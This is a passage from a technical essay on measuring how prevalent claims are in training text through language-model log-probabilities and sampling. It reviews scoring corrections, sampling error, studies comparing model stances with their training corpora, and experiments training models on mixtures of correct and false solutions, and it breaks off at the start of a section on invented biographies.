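This is the pointwise mutual information of the question and the answer, which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists an empty string and the word "Answer:" among the choices for $x_0$, and *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, specifies "Answer:" for three of its tests. Holtzman and colleagues use a short phrase that suits the task, such as "because" when the model must supply a cause.

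They introduced their version to fix surface-form splitting, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. With it, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another set of school science questions.

To see why the correction cures splitting, suppose that one wording accounts for a fraction $f$ of a view's probability, with or without the question. Then

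$$\frac{P(w \mid x)}{P(w \mid x_0)} = \frac{f \cdot P(V \mid x)}{f \cdot P(V \mid x_0)} = \frac{P(V \mid x)}{P(V \mid x_0)}$$

The fraction cancels, so a rare wording scores as well as a common one. But the result is the view's probability divided by the view's general popularity as an answer, not the probability itself.

If the two views from before, A at 0.30 and B at 0.40, have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 after a bare "Answer:", A's ratio is 10. Each of B's five wordings has a ratio of 0.08/0.002 = 40, the same as B as a whole. Splitting B into several wordings therefore no longer lowers its score, but A's share drops from 43% to 20% because A was already more likely than B after the bare "Answer:". The distortion gets worse if $x_0$ already suggests the subject. The views might then have the same probabilities with or without the question, in which case both ratios are 1 and the readout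 is 50% whatever the text contains. Correcting this would mean multiplying each view's ratio by $P(V \mid x_0)$, which again requires a sum over every wording.

Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly argue that, on tests, an answer that fits many questions gets an artificially low corrected score. The correction thus replaces competition among different wordings of an answer with competition among the questions that answer fits.

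*On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) uses the correction to discount popularity deliberately. The idea comes from methods for getting honest answers from a crowd, such as the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. Someone who doesn't know where the Dutch government sits will probably guess Amsterdam. The Hague is an unlikely guess for most questions about cities, so if it comes up often for this one, some writers probably know the answer. Goel therefore divides each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a lone question mark, and picks the answer with the highest ratio.

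He tried this on TruthfulQA with seven base models from the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 families. Picking the answer with the highest raw probability gave a true answer on 34% to 43% of the questions, and picking the one with the highest ratio did so on 50% to 59%. LLaMA-2 7B gained the most, going from 34% to 58%. Its score rose from 33% to 73% on questions that the benchmark labels "misconceptions", but fell from 75% to 8% on the "misinformation" questions, many of which have "I have no comment" as the correct answer.

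This is roughly what we'd expect if the raw probabilities partly reflected popularity and the correction removed that effect. But unusual phrasing could explain part of the gain. Goel also tried shortlisting the most probable answers and picking the one that was least likely without the question. Goel noticed that a longer shortlist could appear to do even better, although with a very long one the question has almost no effect on which answer is picked. Dividing by length, which has no obvious connection with popularity, brought LLaMA-2 7B to 54%, but it didn't help the largest GPT-2 model, which Goel's ratio raised from 36% to 52%.

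A more recent method goes further in the same direction. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, score a claim $y$ twice, once after a description of factual statements ($z_1$) and once after a description of non-factual ones ($z_0$):

$$\hat{E}(y) = \log P(y \mid z_1) - \log P(y \mid z_0)$$

The method divides the score by length, averages it over five paraphrased pairs of descriptions, and converts the result into a probability that the claim is true. This conversion requires assuming how many of the claims are true. On 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, a true statement scored higher than a false one about 69% of the time, with 78% in English and 58% in Hindi. Using only the factual description gave 63%.

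Anything that makes a sentence common in general raises both terms and cancels out. The method is designed to do this, so it can't measure how prevalent a view is in text. It is less clear whether the method also separates truth from popular myth, because writers often present myths as facts, which would raise the first term, and the test statements were mostly short, simple facts.

### Sampling and sorting

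Sampling avoids the need for a list of wordings. If $n_A$ of the sampled answers assert view A and $n_B$ assert view B, the readout for A is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{n_A}{n_A + n_B}$$

The draws are independent, so the readout has the binomial standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad n = n_A + n_B$$

For a true share of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.049 with 100 answers and 0.015 with 1,000. Only answers that take a side count towards $n$. In the earlier knuckle example, 320 of 1,000 samples took a side, so the researcher would need over 3,000 samples to get 1,000 usable answers. Rare views also need large samples, because a view with a 1% share has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 answers.

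Sorting adds an error that more samples won't reduce. Some researchers have grouped samples with automatic clustering, which Wiegreffe and colleagues call noisy. Another language model can also do the sorting. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that recent models, even small ones, agree almost perfectly with human graders on whether a free-form answer matches a reference answer. That result is for exam questions, and deciding which side a rambling forum post takes is harder. If the sorter puts one answer in ten on the wrong side, the error is small for a true share of 60%, which becomes 58%, but large for a true share of 5%, which becomes 14%.

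A readout needs to sample at temperature 1 from the full distribution, as Qian and colleagues do. Many systems by default discard all but the few most probable tokens at each step, which can remove a minority view entirely. A lower temperature exaggerates the majority view's share. At 0.7, the probability of a single-token answer rises from 0.60 to about 0.64 if its only rival has 0.40.

The distortion can be much larger when a view has several wordings, because temperature acts on tokens, not views. In the earlier example, view A has one wording at 0.30 and view B has five at 0.08 each. If each wording is a single token, a temperature of 0.7 raises A's share from 43% to 57%, making the minority view the majority.

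At temperature 1, sampling and summed log-probabilities estimate the same distribution, because a string's probability is the share of samples that would begin with it, given enough samples. Scoring can measure a string that would appear once in a million samples, but only if the researcher thought to include it. Sampling misses rare answers, but it can find unexpected wordings, third views, answers that take no side, and passages that state a myth in order to correct it.

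### First tokens and written answers in tuned models

The two routes also agree only if they measure the same event. The probability that the next token is "C" differs from the probability that the written answer will be option C, and in tuned models the two can be far apart. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models 414 opinion questions, each in ten orders. They compared the option letter that had the highest first-token probability to the choice in the model's written response, which a classifier identified with 99% accuracy.

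The first token disagreed with the written answer on up to 66% of the questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and as few as 13% for the largest. Some mismatches occurred because the response opened with a word like "Sure", and many because the model refused to answer, but a good deal of them had neither cause. When the prompt included a formatting example that ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's top letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. The mismatch also affected scores on factual questions, where the smallest model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens.

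Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, generated 32 million simulated survey responses with ten tuned models. Because the same answer can start with different tokens, they added up the probabilities of first tokens that could begin the same option, such as "Don", "donald" and "Tru" for Donald Trump. First-token answers still changed a lot when they reversed the order of the options or replaced them with letters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the larger models' first-token answers scored 0.27, compared with 0.74 when the software forced the models to write out one of the valid options.

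Neither study tested base models, which seldom refuse or open with pleasantries. But a base model can also produce other text before the answer or instead of it, so the first token is informative only if the prompt ends exactly where the answer must begin.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, compared log-probabilities with direct questions as ways to identify the more plausible sentence in pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They tested base and tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. Summed log-probabilities favoured the more plausible sentence in 71% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the type of pair. With direct questions, two of the three models performed at chance on every prompt. The tuned version of the third, Mistral, scored 84% on pairs like the nanny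 example when asked which sentence was more plausible, compared with 73% using its log-probabilities, but it fell to chance when asked a yes-or-no question about a single sentence.

Plausibility is different from prevalence, and picking the likelier of two sentences is easier than estimating their ratio accurately. Still, the probabilities gave similar results across models, while the prompted judgements depended heavily on the wording. Many of the pairs also used the same words in a different order, which removes most of the effects of length and word frequency without any correction to the score. Researchers can use the same approach by wording rival claims as similarly as possible.

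### A default procedure

For a base model, a sensible default is to sample first and score afterwards, because sampling doesn't require guessing the wordings in advance. The researcher writes the opening of an ordinary passage that leads up to the claim, without listing the answers or asking what people think. They then sample at temperature 1, with no tokens discarded, until about 1,000 continuations take a side. Each continuation should be long enough to include any correction the writer would make.

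Next, the researcher sorts the continuations by view, with a separate group for those that take no side, and checks a few hundred by hand to estimate the sorting error. The result should include the number of answers it is based on and the share that took no side, because a figure of 75% is less informative if only 2% of the continuations took a side.

The researcher can also score the wordings found in the samples by summing each one's raw token log-probabilities, converting the sums to probabilities and adding these within each view. If the totals are far from the sampled shares, there may be missing wordings, a mistake in the code or many passages that state the myth before rejecting it. For a view too rare to appear in the samples, the researcher has to write the wordings by hand, and their total probability gives a minimum for how often the model would state the view. The researcher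 should not divide the scores by length or correct them for prior likelihood, since both change the ratio between the views. If an interface returns only a few token probabilities, the researcher may have to use option letters, but the result then describes quiz answers and should be reported with the letters' raw total probability.

Finally, the researcher should repeat all of this with several differently worded prompts, because wording can affect the readout far more than sampling error does. With 1,000 usable answers, the sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, while changing the prompt in the earlier forum example moved the readout from 16% to 67%.

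## Comparisons with counted training text

When a training corpus is public, researchers can count what it contains and compare the counts with the model's answers. The ideal comparison would take a set of disputed claims, count the passages that assert each answer, and check whether a base model's readouts give the same shares. Published studies approximate this by comparing political documents with models' political answers, or counts of words and phrases with token probabilities.

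### Political stances

After labelling training documents, Ceron and colleagues compared the labels with models' answers. They chose three base models whose training corpora don't overlap: Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon 2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). Olmo 3 was trained on Dolma 3 and then, in midtraining, on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered collection. Falcon's corpus is RefinedWeb, which consists of web pages, and Pythia's is the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, code and other text.

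For the text, they sampled documents from each corpus and used a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to label each one as supporting, opposing or neutral on eight policy positions. If $S$ documents support a position and $O$ oppose it, the stance of the corpus is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O} = 2p - 1, \qquad p = \frac{S}{S+O}$$

Here $p$ is the position's textual prevalence, counted in documents. In the sample from the Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a prevalence of 77% and a stance of 0.54.

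They tested the models on 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as one calling for free childcare on at least three days a week. They wrote six versions of each statement, including a negation and one with the opposite meaning, and paired each version with 12 instructions. Sampling 30 answers to each prompt at temperature 1 gave 2,160 answers per statement, or more than half a million per model. For each model, they averaged the answers on each of eight issues into a stance between −1 and 1, then calculated the correlation between these stances and the corpus's.

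| Base model | Corpus | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Three of the four correlations are high and not much lower than those for Olmo 3's tuned versions, so the match seems to come mostly from pretraining. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers, those that neither agreed nor disagreed. Pythia also leaned slightly towards a restrictive migration policy, although 54% of the Pile documents that took a side were against one.

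The base models' stances were also weak. Olmo 3 and Falcon had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. Weak stances matter more for a readout than for a correlation. A model stance of 0.1 gives a readout of 55%, which would be a poor estimate for text with a stance of 0.54, where the prevalence is 77%.

Ceron and colleagues attribute the base models' weak stances to their inability to follow instructions, even when the prompt is laid out as text to continue. If they are right, the weak stances may reflect the prompts more than what the models learned. A prompt that presents a statement and asks for a verdict makes the model predict how a questionnaire continues. Sampling continuations of an ordinary passage about childcare would test the readout more fairly, but the study didn't do this.

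### What the political correlations can establish

The intervals are so wide because there are only eight issues. The true correlation for Falcon could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect.

The issues are also closely related. Support for four of them counts as left-leaning (environmental protection, social welfare, a liberal society and an open foreign policy), and support for the other four as right-leaning. In all the corpora, the documents lean left on every issue. A model that took the left-leaning side of all eight issues with equal strength would reflect nothing about how common different positions are in the text beyond this overall lean. Yet by the published counts for RefinedWeb, its stances would have a correlation of 0.91 with the text, slightly higher than Falcon's 0.88.

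The correlations show that models and text lean the same way, but are weak evidence that models have learned the balance of text on each issue. A better test would compare issues on which the text leans the same way. In the Pile, for example, 77% of the documents that took a side on environmental protection supported it, but only 59% of those that took a side on an open foreign policy did. A model that tracks prevalence should reproduce that gap.

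A second problem is that the corpora resemble one another. Their stances have an average correlation of 0.96, and for RefinedWeb and the Pile the figure is 0.997. A model that matches one will therefore match the other, whichever it learned from. If $r_{FR}$ is Falcon's correlation with RefinedWeb and $r_{RP}$ is RefinedWeb's with the Pile, then Falcon's correlation with the Pile must lie within

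$$r_{FR}\,r_{RP} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{FR}^2)(1-r_{RP}^2)}$$

Falcon's correlation with its own corpus is 0.88, and that corpus's correlation with the Pile is 0.997, so Falcon's correlation with the Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91. Falcon therefore matches the Pile about as well as it matches its own corpus, even though it wasn't trained on the Pile. This means the study can't show that a model reflects the particular text it learned from. That is less of a problem for estimating a view's prevalence in web text generally, but a readout that only returned the web's average would miss whatever is unusual about a given corpus.

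Correlation also ignores scale. Suppose four views have prevalences of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%, and a model's readouts for them are 54%, 52%, 48% and 46%. The correlation is 1, but the first readout is wrong by 36 percentage points. To test whether a view with a prevalence of 70% gets a readout of 70%, researchers would have to report the average error, or at least the slope of the line relating readouts to prevalences. The slope in this example is 0.1, but an accurate method would have a slope of 1.

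The labels have a similar weakness. GPT-5.4 mini and a second model that Ceron and colleagues considered both did reasonably well on 200 human-labelled documents, but only 26 to 68 of those documents took a side on any one issue. If a classifier put 20% of documents on the wrong side at random, a true prevalence of 80% would appear as 68%. Such errors shrink every figure's distance from 50% by the same proportion, so they hardly affect the correlation, but they make the counts a poor standard for judging a readout's accuracy.

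Errors that favour one side are worse. The classifier is a language model, and earlier research has found that many such models lean left. If it tends to label ambiguous documents as left-leaning, the text will seem closer to the models' lean than it is. An earlier step, in which other language models sorted documents into left, right and neutral, shows some evidence of the opposite error. On news articles, those models correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they probably understated the text's overall left lean.

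Ceron and colleagues also checked that lean using the web addresses of news outlets instead of a classifier's judgement of content. About 85% of the matched documents in Dolma 3 came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) were left-leaning, so the check adds little evidence. They describe their results as associative and don't claim that changing the text would change the models' stances proportionally.

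### Court cases and public opinion

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S, et al., 2025) used more questions and added a comparison with people. It covered 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and gun control. An existing survey had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 people about each case, so their opinions could be compared with the views in a corpus and a model's answers.

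To measure support in the corpus, the researchers searched for documents containing keywords for each case, including the parties' names. For Dolma, an earlier version of Olmo 3's corpus, this produced 57 to 2,005 usable documents per case. Llama 3 70B scored each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), and they converted the average score into a probability of support. For the models, they sampled 30 answers per case at temperature 1, using three question formats with the options in both orders.

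Two tuned versions of the first OLMo model, both trained on Dolma, had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with that corpus. These correlations are lower than Ceron and colleagues' figures but are based on four times as many questions, and both are highly significant. Even the higher one accounts for only about 40% of the variation between cases.

Most models had no significant correlation with the survey respondents. Xu and colleagues used the Williams test, which checks whether one variable's correlations with two others differ significantly, and found that both OLMo models correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma than with any group of respondents. Llama 3 70B and an older model, T0, were exceptions to the general pattern. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.48 with Democrats and 0.53 with RedPajama, a public approximation of its training data, and these did not differ significantly.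 T0 correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, but not significantly more than with the corpora.

Training text and public opinion can differ widely on a single case. *Lange v. California* concerned police entering a home without a warrant. The 57 documents from Dolma averaged 4.76 out of 5 in favour of the Court's decision, while 52.4% of respondents agreed with it. A model that reproduced the text accurately would give a badly wrong estimate of public opinion. The scoring may exaggerate the gap, but people who care about limits on the police probably also write more about warrants.

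This is useful evidence that a view's prevalence in text differs from its prevalence in public opinion, and that models' answers match the text more closely. It is weaker evidence about how well base-model log-probabilities and sampled answers estimate prevalence in text, because all eight models had further training, which can change their answers. Xu and colleagues found no correlation with OLMo's tuning data, but the two tuning datasets had relevant documents for only 15 and 10 of the 32 cases.

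Every model except T0 and the multilingual BLOOMZ correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and a third corpus, OSCAR. That includes GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed. As in the other study, the corpora resemble one another, so a match doesn't identify the text a model learned from.

An average score also doesn't measure prevalence. Ten neutral documents average 3, and so does a mix of five that strongly support a decision and five that strongly oppose it. Two cases with the same share of supporters can have different averages if the supporters of one decision write more forcefully. The search also left out documents longer than about 4,000 words, which may have excluded much of the legal commentary.

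Here too, a language model, Llama 3 70B, scored the documents. On a sample of documents, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a person's, compared with 0.76 between two people on a smaller sample. Llama 3 70B was also one of the eight models tested, so its biases could have affected both the document scores and its own test results. Xu and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the documents and got similar averages, but this only tests whether they had enough documents and would not reveal a consistent bias in the scores.

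### Counting words and phrases

Researchers can count words and phrases across an entire corpus without a classifier, and these counts have some relation to what models know. *NanoKnow* (2026) grouped factual questions by the number of documents in an educational web corpus that contained a verified answer. Nanochat, a small open model trained on that corpus, was more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with 1 to 5. This shows that repetition helps a model learn an answer, but not how the model divides its probability when documents disagree.

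Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared counts with probabilities directly. They paired phrases from each question with related phrases from its answer, and counted how often both occurred in the same document in the Pile. For a question phrase $x$ and an answer phrase $y$, the estimate from the text is

$$P_{\text{text}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{documents containing both } x \text{ and } y}{\text{documents containing } x}$$

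If 1,000 documents mention Marie Curie and 300 of those also mention radium, the estimated probability that a document mentioning Marie Curie also mentions radium is 0.3. Wang and colleagues ranked all the phrase pairs twice, once by this estimate and once by the probability a Pythia model gave to the answer phrase. They call the correlation between the two rankings distributional memorization.

The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, a set of factual questions written by trivia enthusiasts, where it exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. For translation it was not significant at any size, and larger models produced more combinations of source and target phrases that never occurred together in the Pile. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the correlation was above 0.25 for questions that mainly need knowledge, but it fell as models grew. Mathematical word problems showed no significant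 effect.

These differences make sense because a model has to combine patterns to translate a sentence well, and how often two phrases appear in the same document is weak evidence of whether one translates the other. A question about who discovered radium is much more like the questions people would want a readout for. The TriviaQA result is therefore some reason to expect readouts to work best for short factual claims that many documents repeat, and less well for conclusions that a model has to work out.

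Even there, the correlation is modest, and it compares correct answers to different questions. A model could score well by giving high probabilities to well-documented facts and low ones to obscure facts, without correctly dividing its probability between two rival answers to one question. The counts also measure mentions, so a page debunking the knuckle myth would add to the myth's estimated prevalence.

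Counts of single words are an even worse guide. *The One-Word Census* (2026) covers one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories, such as naming a vegetable. Within a category, more frequent words tended to be more popular answers, but the average rank correlation was only 0.30. The top answer's average share was 63%, compared with the 12% expected if answers were drawn in proportion to word frequency. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot", but 92% of the 828 answers were "carrot" and only 4 were "potato".

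Frequency matching concerns how often an answer follows similar prompts, not how common a word is overall, so this result is a less serious failure of the theory than it looks. Recipes often mention potatoes, but almost none of those mentions answer a request to name a vegetable. Further training may also have concentrated the answers. The word frequencies came from a general lexicon, not the models' own corpora, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap is due to each cause.

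The same difficulty affects a negative result in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which examined how models rank news sources. For each source, the study counted documents containing both its name and the phrase "journalistic standards", and found that the counts did not match the models' rankings. But a document that accuses a newspaper of abandoning journalistic standards counts the same as one that praises it. The models' training data was also not public, so the study used other corpora that probably overlap with it.

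### Larger models and longer contexts

Other research compares a model's probabilities with statistics on n-grams, which are sequences of n words. A 5-gram model, for example, predicts each word from the previous four, based on how often each continuation occurred in a corpus. If large language models simply reproduced such counts, their probabilities would be easy to check.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed this relationship through training. They used about 1,400 copies of models saved at different stages and calculated n-grams from each model's own corpus. Early in training, the models' probabilities were closest to word frequencies. They then moved towards the statistics of two-word sequences, then three-word, and so on up to five-word, and matched the shorter sequences less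 closely. After the first few steps, a combination of word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context always explained at least half of the variation in a model's log-probabilities.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, compared Pythia's probabilities on TriviaQA's factual questions with those from the longest matching sequence in the corpus. The correlation peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell slightly, while the models kept getting more questions right. About 89% of the longest matches were five tokens or fewer, so the later gains in accuracy presumably came from information that such short matches can't capture.

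The probabilities of larger Pythia models also match 5-gram scores less closely. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) gave Pythia models 3,085 unfinished sentences and compared the models' probabilities with 5-gram scores. The rank correlation fell from 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion.

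To see why this isn't necessarily bad news for readouts, consider the sentence "After studying the rocks the astronauts brought back, geologists concluded that the moon is made of". A 5-gram model uses only "moon is made of", which writers often follow with a joke about cheese. A larger language model can also use the geologists and the rocks. If $s$ stands for the last four words and $c$ for a full context that ends in them, the 5-gram probability is an average over every such context:

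$$P(w \mid s) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid s)\,P(w \mid c)$$

An ideal model gives $P(w \mid c)$, the frequency of $w$ after the whole context $c$. A 5-gram score instead averages over all contexts that end in the same four words, so the two differ when the earlier words help predict $w$. A model that gets better at matching full-context frequencies should therefore move away from the 5-gram scores, as the larger Pythia models did.

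If larger models make more use of the whole prompt, their readouts may depend more on the mix of sources the prompt suggests. Simple phrase counts would then also be less useful for checking the readouts, because they average over contexts that the models have learned to separate.

Michaelov and colleagues found that the larger models stopped relying on short sequences but relied on 5-grams at least as much as the smaller ones did, so it would be wrong to conclude that larger models are less influenced by repeated text. Their result may differ from Jacobs and Grobol's because Jacobs and Grobol took their 5-grams from Wikipedia and not from the Pile. Where Wikipedia didn't contain a five-word sequence, their method fell back on shorter ones, which must have happened often with sentences that psychologists had invented.

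The pattern also holds for longer sequences. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, searched the whole Pile for text that Pythia models had generated. Measured at each point in the output, the longest run of tokens that also appeared in the Pile averaged 4.2 for the smallest model they tested and 6.2 for the largest. The largest model also predicted the last token of a sequence better if the sequence was more frequent in training. Merrill and colleagues note that this could affect multiple-choice tests, because "a)" is more than twice as common in the Pile as "d)". A readout based on option letters could therefore favour an answer just because it was listed first.

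Jacobs and Grobol also had at least 100 people complete each sentence. The larger models ranked the possible words more like people did, but even the model that matched people best often gave probabilities that were far too low. Words that three out of four people gave received an average probability of only about 0.25. Probabilities can therefore be wrong by a factor of three despite a respectable correlation, 0.49 in this case. This isn't direct evidence that the models fail to match frequencies in their training text, because people's completions are not a sample of that text.

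Another possible reason larger models depart from short counts is that they infer which answer is correct and favour it beyond its share of the text. Their readouts would then become worse estimates of prevalence as their answers improved. Observational studies can't easily rule this out, because correct answers are often the common ones, and nobody knows exactly how often each rival answer appears in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Researchers can settle this only by training models on mixtures with proportions they have chosen. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that a model given one correct and one corrupted solution to each problem came to favour the correct ones.

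## Models trained on known mixtures of contradictory claims

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov trained models from scratch on a corpus containing both correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems, so the proportions that an estimate should recover were known in advance. The models generally stayed close to the corpus frequencies when the incorrect solutions all followed one false rule. When the errors were random, the larger models overrepresented correct solutions relative to their share of the corpus.

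### A corpus that is half wrong

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an error. In one version of the corpus the errors are random, so a step that should end in 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11. In another the errors are "coherent", meaning a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c, produces every error for a given type of problem.

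After training, Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

For random errors, the sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced, an average of 12 per problem. Only one of these appears in the corpus, and it appears as often as the correct solution, so a model that matched the corpus frequencies would score exactly 50%, however many errors were possible. The score uses the full probability of each solution with no correction for length, as a readout should.

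With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% to the correct solution. All four training runs were clearly above 50%, and the figure was 59.4% for a second corpus in which each problem appears with only one solution. Estimates based on these models would overstate the prevalence of correct answers by about 9 percentage points.

With coherent errors, the figure at 86 million parameters was 48.8%. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which raised their probability a little. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the correct one got 49.3% at that size and between 46.7% and 48.3% in the smaller models. The false rule therefore got at least its full share of the probability, although it was always wrong.

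The same thing happened in ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered the names in a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs, consistently replacing "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo", and trained models on an even mix of original and altered text. On new paragraphs, the models assigned the original version a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of cases.

A plausible explanation is that a model can learn one procedure for finding correct answers and use it on every problem, but has to memorise each random error separately. A false rule is also a procedure, so the model can reuse it too. Krestnikov first put this in terms of compression, predicting that a false rule would get less probability if it took more information to store. That prediction failed, as the correct solution's share at 86 million parameters was no higher when the false rule used a table of 64 constants (51.3%) than when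 it used one (55.6%).

That 55.6% is also an exception to the main result. The rule with one constant is a coherent error, yet it got less than half of the probability at every model size. The rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, but nobody has shown why this should matter.

### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the effect

Researchers often compare the correct answer with only one wrong answer. By that measure, the models trained on random errors seem to favour the truth far more strongly, as this table shows.

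| Parameters | Correct share against all possible errors | Correct share against the one error in the corpus | Pairs in which the correct solution scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% |

For the largest model, the correct solution is 9.0 points above 50% when every error counts, 27.6 points above when compared with only the single error, and 37.4 points above when measured by the share of pairs. The two pairwise measures therefore overstate the effect three- to fourfold.

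They do so because the model hasn't fully memorised which error goes with which problem, so it divides the errors' half of the probability among many candidates. If it divided that 50% evenly among 12 errors, each would get about 4%. The correct solution, with its 50%, would then have 92% of the probability in a comparison with any one of them. This resembles surface-form splitting, except that the probability is divided among different wrong answers rather than different wordings of one answer.

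Krestnikov showed this directly by replacing one false rule with two and choosing between them at random for each problem. The correct solution scored higher in 79% of pairs, up from 47%, but its share against all the errors combined stayed at 48%. Taking a model's most probable answer has the same flaw, because the correct answer can rank first just because the errors are split among several wrong answers.

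Adding up the probabilities of every possible error can make a small model seem to prefer falsehood more than it does. Much of the apparent preference behind the smallest model's 18.6% is probability given to answers it never encountered in training. On a similar set of problems with no errors in the training text, a model of that size gave the correct solution only 64.1% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the largest. The problem gets worse as the list of alternatives grows. For Wikipedia paragraphs in which one name could be replaced by any of about 2,800 others, a model with 86 million parameters gave the true name 5.6%, even though it had trained on unaltered text.

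Researchers could check a readout for leakage by testing the model on a few undisputed claims. If the model gives an undisputed answer only 65%, then 65% for a disputed answer is weak evidence of how common that answer is in the training text.

### Unequal mixtures

An even split is the least informative test of a readout, because a model that ignored how often each answer appeared could also score 50%. Krestnikov therefore trained 86-million-parameter models on one, two or four different random errors per problem.

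| Errors per problem | Frequency matching | Measured correct share | Solutions of equal length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The correct share falls as correct solutions get rarer, but by 20 points instead of the 30 that frequency matching predicts. That is a slope of 0.67, where exact matching would give 1. For solutions of equal length the slope is 0.86. With four errors per problem, a researcher who took the 36% at face value would think the correct answer was nearly twice as common as it was. Krestnikov ran each mixture just twice and concludes only that the preference for correct answers doesn't shrink as the number of errors per problem grows.

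For a single false rule, which is more like a popular myth, the study reports results for unequal mixtures only as comparisons between paired correct and false solutions. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models with 3.5 million parameters gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, they did so in 90% of pairs.

The 72% and 90% figures are percentages of problems, and each problem counts in full however narrow the margin. A model that perfectly matched a 60% frequency of false solutions on every problem would favour the false solution in 100% of pairs, so these figures don't show that the model exaggerates the majority.

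Suppose a less accurate model gives the false solution 70% of the probability on 72 problems out of 100 and 34% on the other 28. Its average is 60%, which matches the text. Another model might give it 51% on the same 72 problems and 49% on the rest, for an average of about 50%. Both models favour the false solution in 72% of pairs. The pair results show that these models favour the more frequent answer, but not how close a readout would be to 60% or 80%.

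### Errors the model can predict

Real errors often depend on something visible in the text. For example, a believer in one conspiracy theory may well repeat others. Krestnikov built an arithmetic version of this with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The wrong answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus a number from a ten-entry table, selected by the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. A model could therefore learn which wrong answer would appear.

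These models gave the correct solution only 43% to 45% of the combined probability of that solution and the possible errors, which were listed in the same way as before. With random errors the figure was 54% to 57%, and with one false rule it was 49% to 51%. When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, it was 48% to 49%. The differences between these conditions persisted wherever the researcher tested them in larger models, but they may depend on the model's design. A model with 413 million parameters and an older architecture gave correct solutions only 51% of the probability against random errors.

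This doesn't quite show that the models gave predictable falsehoods more probability than the truth. In the models with 474 million parameters, the correct solution got 65% when compared only with the wrong answer that the table selected. If both averages held for a single problem, the correct solution would have about 43% of the probability, the selected error about 23%, and all other errors the remaining third. The models may simply have been worse at the arithmetic, since the corpora contained different problems. Krestnikov saved only the ratios between probabilities, which aren't enough to settle the question.

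### Conflicting biographies

Researchers also use biographies because a model can calculate the answer to a multiplication but has to memorize where somebody went to university. The people are invented, so the model can't have learned anything about them before.

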